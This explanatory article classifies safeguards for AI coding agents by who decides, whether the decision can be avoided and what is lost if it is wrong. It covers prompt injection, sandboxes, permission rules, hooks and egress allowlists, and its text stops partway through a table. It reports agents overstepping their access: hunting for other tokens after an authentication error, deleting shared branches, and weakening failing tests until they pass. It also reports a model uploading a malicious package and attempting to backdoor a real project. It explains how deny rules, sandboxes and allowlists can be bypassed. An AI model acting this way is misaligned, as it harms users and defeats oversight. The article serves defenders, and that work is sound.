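# Safeguards for AI coding agents, classified by how reliable they are and what they can guarantee

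## What a coding agent does and how it can cause harm

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop to read files, run commands and edit code. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor. Earlier coding assistants suggested lines that a programmer could accept or ignore, whereas an agent takes actions itself, often with the programmer's access to files, networks and accounts. A wrong step can therefore delete data, publish a secret or put a flaw into a program that other people run.

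A safeguard is anything that makes a harmful action by the agent impossible, less likely or less damaging. It can be a fixed rule that software enforces, a judgement by a model, or a decision by a person. Fixed rules can sometimes support a guarantee that a specific event cannot happen as long as stated conditions hold. Models and people catch harmful actions only some of the time. The events a safeguard covers depend on how the agent acts on a machine and where its actions go wrong.

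### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, passes it text, carries out its tool calls and applies the safeguards. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the permissions in force, and the user's request.
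2. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example a shell command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

A single request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

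The model acts on the machine only by sending tool calls to the harness. Each call contains a tool's name and arguments, and the harness can refuse it before anything happens. Codex also has a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a process can reach, but it applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools from other suppliers have to bring their own restrictions. A short command can also do much more than its text shows. For example, the command that runs a project's tests starts whatever code the test files contain, and that code needs no further permission from the model or the harness unless a sandbox confines it.

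The prompt grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so text from a file the agent opened early in a task is still there at the end, unless the harness has replaced the history with a summary to save space. Labels show whether a message came from the system, the developer, the user or the model, and how much weight it should get, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

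### What the agent works with

An agent edits code in a repository, a folder of source files and their change history. Teams usually keep a shared copy on a hosting service such as GitHub, where people, including strangers if the repository is public, can report bugs in entries called issues. A developer or an agent proposes a change to the shared code by opening a pull request, which shows the changed lines so someone can read them before merging. The build pipeline is the set of automatic jobs that test the code, package it and, in many projects, release it. Because these jobs often have their own secrets and deployment rights, changes to build scripts should be reviewed as carefully as security-critical code, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit.

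Most projects also depend on packages, which are other people's libraries that developers download from public registries such as PyPI, the main registry for Python. Installing a package can run its authors' code on the machine.

Agents can reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. Anthropic created MCP and has since donated it to a body within the Linux Foundation, according to its *Trustworthy agents in practice*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a database query, with a description of each for the model to read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a developer can inspect a local server's code and pin its version, but the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour after the developer has approved it.

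Configuration files also steer the agent. Files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md hold plain-language instructions that the harness adds to the prompt in each session. Settings files control the harness, and can list commands that need no approval or define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. Both kinds of file are often stored in the repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a settings file in a newly downloaded repository defined a hook, and Claude Code ran it at start-up before asking whether the user trusted the folder, without any decision by the model. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read such files until the user has confirmed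 that they trust the folder.

An agent on a developer's machine can in principle do whatever the developer can. Claude Code, for example, can run any command that the user could, subject to its permission settings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. OWASP estimates that such an agent's blast radius, the most damage its access would let it cause, is the same as that of a laptop an attacker has taken over.

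### An example task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug reported in a public issue. The agent reads the issue, installs a package, runs the tests and opens a pull request. It works on the developer's machine, which also holds two things the task doesn't require: a cloud credential that gives access to the company's stored data, and a deployment token that lets its holder release a new version of the product.

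| Step | What comes from outside | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Text by a stranger | The text redirects the agent |
| Install a package | Code and documentation by the package's authors | The installation runs hostile code, or the agent picks the wrong package |
| Run the tests | The new package's code; error messages that return to the prompt | Code under test reads the credential or the token |
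| Open a pull request | Nothing; text and code leave the machine | The request exposes a secret, or carries a flaw into the shared code |

An agent can choose the wrong package, as in the second row, even if no one has attacked it. Models sometimes suggest package names that do not exist, and OWASP warns that attackers watch for these names and register malicious packages under them.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

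Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a setting in which a second model, instead of the user, decides whether the agent's riskier actions go ahead. It gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. This behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, a restricted model it sells for cybersecurity work, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

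In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. For example, it may treat a shared resource as a test copy. Mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. In another case from the log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster. This could be a mistake about whose job it was, or overeagerness, because the agent had no authority to guess.

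Prompt injection is the cause of harm that involves an attacker. Text in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Levi's *GitLost* describes a case close to the example task. An outsider could make GitHub's own workflow agent disclose data from an organisation's private repositories by posting a crafted issue in one of its public repositories.

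The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues a goal of its own. In March Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. It later found four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and it examined three of them in depth. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic classed the behaviour as misalignment of two kinds: reasoning biased towards the conclusion that the internet was a simulation, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.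 These incidents make the category harder to apply, because under the March definition they look more like extreme overeagerness than like a model with its own aims. The label matters little if a safeguard blocks an action whatever its cause, and Anthropic describes the defence against all four causes of harm in this way.

The list omits misuse by the user, malicious or careless, which Anthropic elsewhere counts as a separate risk. In one of its internal exercises, in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic calls this a direct prompt injection because the attacker's instructions came through the user rather than through content the agent had read. A safeguard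 that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would not catch this, because the user pasted in the instruction.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one text, whereas a conventional program usually keeps them separate. No current model reliably distinguishes the two. In the usual case, as Microsoft describes it, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the application sends the model the request joined to the page's text. If the page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it. Likewise, an agent searching an inbox might find an email that contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and comply.

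The attacker needs only a plain text file. The text can also be invisible to people, for instance white letters on a white background. A coding agent can encounter such text in issues, pull request comments, README files, error messages, release notes and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. An injection in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, or in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, returns to the prompt each time the agent starts.

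The technique is serious because the attacker can use the access the agent already has, without having to steal any. Security engineers call an agent used this way a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to act for them. In the example task, the agent that reads the issue can also read the developer's cloud credential, which the issue's author cannot.

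A prompt injection can succeed without causing harm. For example, an agent might follow an attacker's injected instruction to write its summary in verse, which hurts nobody. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

### Three harms

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names two main risks: rogue actions (unintended, harmful or policy-violating ones) and the disclosure of sensitive data. Coding agents need a third category because the code they write is itself run, and bad code can reach production, the live system that customers use.

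A harmful action changes something that should have stayed as it was. Anthropic's incident log includes the deletion of shared branches (parallel lines of work in a repository) and an attempt to change the structure of a production database. The damage happens as soon as the tool call runs, and the people affected often notice.

An agent can disclose confidential data without damaging any system. Anthropic observes that after a prompt-injected agent has sent data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Disclosure can also happen without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to email "Mike" about a project and picks the wrong Mike. According to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026), coding agents exposed more than 13,000 internal images, including billing records,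 from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories during AI-assisted code reviews.

An agent can cause harm by writing bad code even when its own actions are routine, such as editing a file and opening a pull request. The harm comes later, when the code runs in the build pipeline or on a customer's computer with whatever access it has there. Ordinary mistakes are enough to cause it. OWASP lists agents that delete failing tests or weaken them until they pass, and agents that choose package versions with known vulnerabilities. According to OWASP, such changes get through review when agents edit files outside the task and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change overlook the rest.

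Deliberate sabotage can take the same route. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malware into a real open-source project, bundled with a working bug fix. A person stopped it by reading the changed lines and objecting in public. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

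A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing against another. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic notes that this covers only file changes, not changes to databases or deployments. It also cannot undo the leak of a secret. Read-only access to a database prevents the agent from deleting data through that connection, but the agent can still read the data and pass it on.

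A safeguard can work as its designers intended and still fail to prevent harm. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code inside a virtual machine and can contact only the network addresses on an egress allowlist. Anthropic reports a case in which a malicious file led the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist had to permit connections to Anthropic, so it did not block the upload. The virtual machine protected the rest of the user's computer throughout.

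Other controls miss bad code. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model that judges risky actions does not examine edits inside the project folder, because people can review them later through the repository's history. The quality of the fix in the example task therefore depends on the tests and on whoever reviews the pull request. But reviewing the pull request does not protect against disclosure. If the agent has copied the cloud credential into the description of a public pull request, the credential is public as soon as the request opens, even if the reviewer later rejects the request.

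## How published frameworks sort safeguards

Several companies that build or host coding agents have published schemes for classifying safeguards. The schemes use different criteria: who makes the decision, what happens to an attack, where the safeguard sits, or how urgently a team needs it. They also use "deterministic" in different senses, so two schemes can give the same label to safeguards that offer very different protection.

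### Sorting by who decides

*Balancing speed and safety*, a framework from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tags each control as deterministic, non-deterministic or human. Deterministic controls check code against fixed rules, such as a ban on passwords in source files. Non-deterministic controls rely on a model's judgement, as when a model checks a pull request for changes outside the task. AWS reserves human review for decisions about risk that it thinks neither kind of tool can make.

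Some controls carry two tags. A hook can run a scanner whenever someone saves a file, or it can prompt the agent to check its own work at the end of a task. Human review is tagged both non-deterministic and human. Reviewers work with a model's notes on the pull request, and AWS also calls the reviewers non-deterministic because they can miss things. The two tags therefore overlap, but it is still useful to separate people from models because they fail in different ways. AWS warns that people who have to approve every change start approving by reflex. A model doesn't tire, but an attacker can redirect it with text it reads.

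Díaz and colleagues divide Google's safeguards into two layers. The rule-based layer uses policy engines, which are programs outside the model that intercept each action and check it against written rules. Such an engine might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Its rules can also depend on earlier steps. For instance, it might hold back outgoing email after the agent has read data from a suspicious source. The reasoning-based layer combines training the agent's model on examples of attacks with small guard models that look for signs of an attack and models that predict whether a plan will end badly.

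Google combines two layers, rules and models, because each can partly cover the other's weakness. A simple rule cannot determine whether emailing a document summary is what the user wants or a leak. A model can take the context into account, but it may fail against a new kind of attack.

The layers can also mix. In Google's design, a model's prediction that a plan is risky can trigger a stricter rule, so the outcome depends partly on the model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) divides guardrails, meaning checks built around a model, into neural ones, which use trained models, and symbolic ones, which apply explicit rules. It argues that only symbolic guardrails can give guarantees, and that a guardrail is still probabilistic if a language model writes its rules or applies them.

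This is clearly right when a model carries out the rules. When a model only writes them, it depends on when the model does so. If it writes new rules for each task, injected text may influence them. If it drafts a rule once and an engineer checks and finalizes the wording, later decisions no longer depend on the model, though the rule may still be a bad one, as a human-written rule may be.

### Sorting by what happens to an attack

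Microsoft classifies defences as probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the system contains a model. Microsoft also classifies each defence by whether it prevents an injection, detects it, or limits its impact once it has succeeded.

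The examples are spread unevenly across this grid. Microsoft's main tools for prevention and detection are probabilistic. One of them, Spotlighting, marks outside text to help the model tell it from the user's instructions. Another, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known attacks. Microsoft calls deterministic detection of prompt injection an open research problem. Its research system FIDES aims to prevent injections deterministically by tracking where data came from.

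Most deterministic measures in use limit the impact of an attack. After an outside researcher showed that an injected instruction could leak data through an image URL, Microsoft blocked that route in software, so the leak now fails even if the model follows the instruction. Access controls belong in the same category, because they limit which data an injected instruction can reach.

### Sorting by place

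Anthropic sorts defences by the component they protect: the environment the agent runs in, the model, or the external content the agent reads. Sandboxes and virtual machines are environment defences and set a hard limit on what the agent can reach. System prompts, classifiers and training are model defences and influence what the agent tends to do.

Where a safeguard sits in a system doesn't always show how reliable it is. For external content, Anthropic recommends both limiting tools' permissions, which software can enforce, and having a small model inspect what the tools return. It also distinguishes checking a tool from checking its data, since a GitHub connector can pass a malware check and still load a README file that contains injected instructions.

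GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) also sorts safeguards by place, but it orders them so that each layer limits the damage from failures in the layers above it. It describes Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents as automatic jobs on GitHub's servers. The lowest layer, the substrate, consists of a virtual machine and containers that isolate the parts of the system from one another. This isolation holds even if the agent runs arbitrary code inside its own container. The configuration layer above it sets which parts load, how they connect and which access tokens each receives. The planning layer divides the work into stages and controls what passes between them.

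In the planning layer, the agent cannot write to GitHub directly. Its proposed changes wait in a buffer until it has finished. Software then discards types of change that the workflow's author has not allowed, limits the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and other unwanted content. GitHub labels all of this "deterministic analysis", but the steps give different guarantees. The limit on pull requests holds whatever they contain, while the filter for secrets can remove only the secrets it detects.

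### Sorting by priority

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It separates three mandatory controls from six recommended ones. The mandatory controls block network connections to arbitrary sites, file writes outside the project's workspace, and any changes the agent makes to its own configuration files. The recommended controls include limiting which files the agent can read, running it in a full virtual machine, and giving it only the secrets its task needs.

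NVIDIA's mandatory controls are those that, in the team's experience, stop the most serious attacks that start with prompt injection. The labels therefore reflect importance, and a recommended control can be as reliable as a mandatory one. For example, running the agent in a virtual machine is only recommended, although it isolates the agent more strongly than a sandbox that shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. NVIDIA also treats inaccurate or manipulated output as the user's responsibility and leaves it out of the guidance, so the scheme barely covers bad code.

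The frameworks classify human approval differently. AWS puts it in a class of its own, while Microsoft treats it as a way to limit impact. In Google's scheme, it is one of three possible results of a policy check, alongside allowing and blocking the action. Anthropic treats it as a form of supervision, the alternative to containing the agent. NVIDIA uses it as a fallback for actions that no rule allows or forbids, and does not let it override a company's bans. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, groups it with input filters and monitoring as protection that works while the agent runs.

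These placements are compatible because they describe different properties of the same safeguard. A person decides whether to allow the action, a program holds it until the person decides, and the purpose is to limit harm. A single set of classes cannot record all three properties.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

AWS and Microsoft use "deterministic" to mean different things. AWS calls a control deterministic if it produces the same result every time, while Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack fails.

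A code scanner that looks for patterns of known flaws gives the same report each time it examines the same code, so it meets AWS's definition of deterministic. But it can't detect a flaw for which it has no pattern, and AWS notes that code can pass every deterministic check and still be functionally wrong. A build pipeline that stops at every critical finding can guarantee that code with a reported critical finding won't pass through it, but this guarantee doesn't cover flaws the scanner missed.

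The same problem affects filters that look for known attack phrases. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on them in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A phrase filter guarantees very little, even though it contains no model and always treats the same text the same way.

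A language model can also be made repeatable. Models normally pick each token, a word or piece of a word, with some randomness. At a setting called temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which should remove the randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

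The main cause was the load on the server. Servers process requests from several users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses. When Thinking Machines changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A guard model run in this way would give the same verdict on the same input every time, even when that verdict is wrong. This helps engineers reproduce and study failures, but it also means that an attack that has worked once will work again on the same input. AWS would presumably still tag this safeguard as non-deterministic because it relies on a model's judgement. AWS's tags therefore depend more on whether a model makes the decision than on whether the decision is repeatable.

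Steering files, AWS's name for instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, are harder to classify. AWS's summary table lists "Steering files loaded" as deterministic and the steering documents themselves as non-deterministic. Both labels are correct because they refer to different events. Loading follows a fixed rule. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the project's main file at the start of every session, skips any file larger than 4 MiB and can log which files it loaded.

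The steering file is certain to load, but the model may not obey it. Anthropic describes the contents as context, which the model tries to follow with no guarantee of strict compliance. If two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. One of Anthropic's sample files includes an instruction never to push changes directly to the main branch, the primary copy of the code. A model that overlooks this instruction can still attempt the push, but a branch protection rule on the hosting service would reject it.

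Other sources use "deterministic" for anything that works without a language model. David C does so, and *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) applies the word to controls written in ordinary, testable code. A control can be deterministic in this sense and still let an attack succeed. The paper also argues that a non-deterministic component cannot be a trustworthy control for another non-deterministic component. That is true if "trustworthy" means able to give a guarantee, but it is too strong as a general rule, since AWS and Google both use models to catch problems that fixed rules miss.

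Using separate terms for the two ideas is clearer. Deterministic enforcement means that a fixed rule, evaluated outside the model, determines whether an action takes place. "Guarantee" is the term for Microsoft's idea. Deterministic enforcement can support a guarantee, but someone still has to name the event that cannot happen and check the conditions it depends on.

### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

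**Who or what decides?** The answer can be a fixed rule, a model or a person, and it should describe the decision on the action itself. A product with several parts needs an answer for each, because calling the whole product deterministic or probabilistic would hide the differences between them. For example, according to *guardscope* (2026), LlamaFirewall combines a detector for attempts to bypass a model's safety training, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a code scanner.

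**Can the decision be avoided?** A sound rule doesn't help if the agent can act without triggering it. NVIDIA explains that a check in the harness covers only the tool call, while operating system restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. In the example task, a harness rule might stop the agent from opening the cloud credential file, but code in the newly installed package could still read the file when the tests run, unless the sandbox blocked that too.

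Exceptions are another way around a decision. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox. The original version of Claude Cowork ran everything inside the virtual machine, and no component could grant such an exception. The order in which rules are checked also matters. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules before ask or allow rules, so a broad permission cannot cancel a specific ban.

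Some safeguards work only if the agent cooperates. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* describes a record that links each requirement to the files and tests that implement it. The agent has to call a tool to keep the record up to date, so the paper excludes the record from its deterministic controls and relies on checking it afterwards. Kim and colleagues call the ideal "complete mediation", in which the system verifies and authorises every access to a sensitive resource.

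**What is lost if the decision is wrong?** Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. In its experience, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage has grown as agents gain abilities and access. To estimate the damage from prompt injection, David C suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. In the example task, that includes anything the cloud credential and the deployment token allow.

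The table applies the three questions to ten common safeguards in that task. The last column assumes that no other safeguard steps in.

| Safeguard | Who or what decides? | Can the decision be avoided? | What is lost if it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering file | The agent's own model | Yes, the model can ignore the file | Anything the agent's access allows |
| Injection detector | A separate model | Yes, if text reaches the prompt without a scan | Control of the agent, including its use of both credentials |
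| Classifier for risky actions | A second model | Yes, by actions it does not examine | Whatever the permitted action damages or discloses |
| Deny rule in the harness | A fixed rule | Yes, by a program that an allowed command starts | The file or service that the rule should protect |
| Operating-system sandbox | A fixed rule | Only through tools outside it, approved exceptions or flaws in the sandbox or kernel | Files and credentials elsewhere on the machine |
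| Egress allowlist | A fixed rule | Only by traffic that does not pass through it | Any data the agent can read |
| Read-only database access | A fixed rule | Yes, if the agent finds a credential that allows writing | The contents of the database |
| Approval prompt | The developer | Yes, by actions the developer has already allowed | Whatever the approved action damages or discloses |
| Code scanner that can stop a build | A fixed rule | Yes, through an exception or a release outside the pipeline | The security of the released product |
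| Required review of a pull request | Another developer | Yes, by anyone who can bypass the requirement | The integrity of the shared code |

Half of these safeguards use fixed rules, but they differ greatly in how easily an agent can get around them. This also depends on the rest of the system. For example, the build pipeline may stop at every critical finding, but an agent that holds the deployment token could release the product without using the pipeline.

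A fixed rule can also be wrong even when nobody bypasses it. For example, an egress allowlist is wrong if it includes a destination where an attacker can receive data. After Claude Cowork uploaded a user's documents to an attacker's account, Anthropic concluded that each entry on such a list grants access to every function available at that address.

### Why least privilege is not a class of its own

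Least privilege means giving the agent only the access that its present task needs. This limits the damage from a wrong decision. If the developer in the example removes the cloud credential and the deployment token from the machine, an injection detector will miss as many attacks as before, but a missed attack can no longer expose the company's stored data or release a new version of the product.

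Least privilege is a principle for deciding where to limit an agent's access, rather than a form of deterministic enforcement. Kim and colleagues likewise list it as a design principle, separate from the defence mechanisms that put it into practice. Microsoft describes fine-grained permissions as a deterministic way to reduce the harm from prompt injection, and Anthropic points out that nothing can steal a credential from a sandbox if the credential never enters it. In both cases, the certainty comes from the mechanism that enforces the limit, such as a database that refuses writes or a sandbox that keeps files out of reach.

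Some ways of choosing an agent's permissions are more reliable than others. Díaz and colleagues want permissions to change with the agent's current task, so that an agent asked for creative writing cannot delete files. An administrator could write a rule for what each task requires, the user could choose, or a model could infer it from the request. If the model overestimates the access a task needs, the software will enforce permissions that are too broad.

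Even when an agent has only the access its task requires, a mistake can do widespread damage. If the developer asks the agent to release the new version instead of fixing a bug, the agent needs the deployment token, and a wrong decision could send a harmful release to every customer.

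## Deterministic gates on the agent's actions

A gate holds an action until a fixed rule allows or refuses it. Coding agents have gates at several points between the model and the outside world. Permission rules and hooks check the tool call the model requests. An operating-system sandbox checks what the resulting programs try to do, and a network proxy checks the connections they try to open. A virtual machine gives those programs a separate, simulated computer to run on. Each can support a guarantee, but the guarantees cover different events and depend on different conditions.

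### Permission rules

In Claude Code, a permission rule names a tool, such as the shell, and often a pattern, such as any command that begins with `git push`. A deny rule refuses matching calls, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user, and an allow rule lets them run without a question. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness treats a shell command as follows:

1. It splits a compound command into its parts, so that a harmless first part cannot carry a forbidden second part past the rules.
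2. It strips certain wrappers, which are programs such as `timeout` that only start another program.
3. It compares each part with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. One denied part stops the whole command.
4. If no rule settles the matter, the session's permission mode determines whether the user, a classifier or nobody reviews the command. Commands on a built-in read-only list normally run without a prompt.

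The model is not involved in this comparison. A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, and an organisation can set rules through managed settings that its developers cannot override. The exception is that a mod, a plug-in that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule would block if the machine has no managed settings and the session has no business login.

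A deny rule therefore guarantees that Claude Code will not run a matching tool call, as long as the session has loaded the rule, the harness compares the rule with the call correctly, and no installed mod can approve the call.

How well a deny rule works depends on what it names. A rule against the whole shell tool removes the tool from the model's context, so it doesn't rely on matching command text. A rule against `git push` does, and may miss the same push written another way. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It will usually stop an agent that pushes by mistake, but it is a weak defence against one that an attacker has redirected or that looks for another way after a refusal.

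Command rules have a narrower role in Codex. According to OpenAI, they determine whether a command that would run outside the sandbox is allowed, forbidden or subject to the user's approval, based on the command's opening words. The sandbox sets the main limit, and the rules handle exceptions to it.

### Hooks

A hook that runs before each tool call can apply tests that a pattern cannot express. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of one that blocks recursive deletion. When the model requests a shell command, the harness checks whether the hook applies to that tool and type of command. If so, it runs the hook's script and passes it a description of the call. If the script finds the forbidden option in the command, it returns a refusal with a reason, and the harness drops the call and shows the model the reason. If the script returns nothing, the call continues to the ordinary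 permission check.

Hooks have a serious weakness in that Claude Code normally proceeds without the check if the script crashes, has a mistyped path or exceeds its time limit. Even exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure, does not block the call by itself. Since version 2.1.295, the `onFailure` setting can make a failed hook stop the action.

With that setting on, a hook script guarantees that a tool call it is configured to inspect runs only if the script has finished without refusing it. This guarantee holds as long as hooks are switched on, the agent cannot change the script or its settings, and no installed mod can overrule a refusal.

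Claude Code also lets a hook use a language model to make its decision. Such a hook is a probabilistic safeguard, even though the harness runs it every time.

### Operating-system sandboxes

Programs must go through the kernel to open files or network connections, and a sandbox further restricts which requests the kernel grants. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use the built-in Seatbelt framework. The harness starts a command with a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel refuses the rest. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which gives the command its own view of the machine, where some folders are read-only, others are absent, and there is no outside network connection. Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel filter that blocks chosen types of request. Any process the command starts inherits the same limits.

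The two products have different defaults. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | Working folder, a temporary folder, folders the user adds | Current folder and temporary folders |
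| Network | No domains at first; each new one needs a decision | Off; unrestricted if the user turns it on without the proxy |
| Read-only inside the writable folders | Files from which Claude Code loads settings or code; Git's hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Ways out of the sandbox | A retry that someone or something approves; a list of excluded commands | Approval, or a rule for the command |

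Claude Code's sandbox limits writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. In the example task, code from the new package could read the developer's cloud credential during the tests, but it could not change files elsewhere on the machine or contact an unapproved server.

Two further defaults weaken the boundary. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to retry it outside. In manual mode the user decides whether to allow the retry, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions the retry runs without review. An administrator can change both defaults, with one setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable and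 another that disables retries outside the sandbox.

With those settings, the sandbox guarantees that a command and every process it starts cannot write to a file outside the permitted folders, as long as the kernel enforces the policy correctly and no program outside the sandbox writes to the file for them.

The boundary lets an agent work with fewer interruptions, because commands inside it don't need individual approval. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure prevented attacks, and whether fewer prompts make the user safer depends on what the boundary stops.

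### Egress allowlists

A sandbox can cut off the network completely, but most coding tasks need some of it, if only to download packages. An egress allowlist restores chosen destinations. In Claude Code, the process works like this:

1. The sandbox removes the direct route to the network. The only way out is a connection to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
2. Settings in the command's environment tell programs to send their traffic to the proxy.
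3. A program asks the proxy to connect it to a host, such as a package registry.
4. The proxy compares the host's name with the denied and allowed domains. An unlisted host needs a decision, or the proxy refuses it outright if the user has set a strict allowlist.
5. The proxy looks up the host's address. It refuses names that lead only to the developer's own machine or to certain local services, such as the one from which cloud servers obtain credentials.
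6. If the host passes, the proxy opens the connection and relays the traffic, normally without decrypting it.

The first step enforces the network restriction, so a hostile program that ignores the environment settings has no connection at all. Most database drivers, though harmless, also ignore the settings and so cannot reach even an allowed host from inside the sandbox. A developer who needs such a driver may exclude the command that uses it from the sandbox, but this also removes the command's file limits.

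An allowlist is a fixed rule only for the hosts it covers. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user decides whether to allow an unlisted host. In auto mode, the model names the hosts that a command needs and a classifier reviews them, so access to unlisted hosts depends on a probabilistic safeguard. A strict allowlist removes both the user's decision and the classifier's review, so only the fixed rule applies. OpenAI's policy for its own staff's Codex sessions allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

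A strict allowlist lets a sandboxed process open outside connections only to listed hosts, as long as the proxy is the process's only route out and connects to the same host it checked.

This guarantee covers only the first server the process connects to. It does not cover what the process sends there, whose account receives it, or where the server forwards it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. It also warns of domain fronting, in which a large hosting network passes an encrypted request on to a different site from the one named to the proxy. A team that needs to control the content has to run a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

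### Shared kernels, gVisor and virtual machines

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary Docker containers all leave the agent's programs on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. NVIDIA points out that coding agents run arbitrary code by design, which gives hostile code a chance to attack the kernel directly. A kernel flaw can expose the whole computer, however strict the sandbox policy is.

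gVisor puts another layer in between. It is a program that acts as a kernel for the code inside a container and handles that code's requests itself, passing only a limited set to the real kernel. Anthropic uses it for the code that its chat product, claude.ai, runs on the company's servers.

A full virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, starts this guest kernel and gives it simulated hardware. Programs inside send their requests to the guest kernel, and any request involving something outside the virtual machine passes through the simulated hardware to the hypervisor. The host shares only selected folders. Claude Cowork runs code this way, using Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors. Its users can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

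| Isolation | What handles the agent's system requests | Where a flaw would allow an escape | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-kernel sandbox | The host's kernel | The host's kernel or the sandbox policy | Little delay, but a large shared component to trust |
| gVisor | A separate kernel program | gVisor or the host functions it uses | Starting a container |
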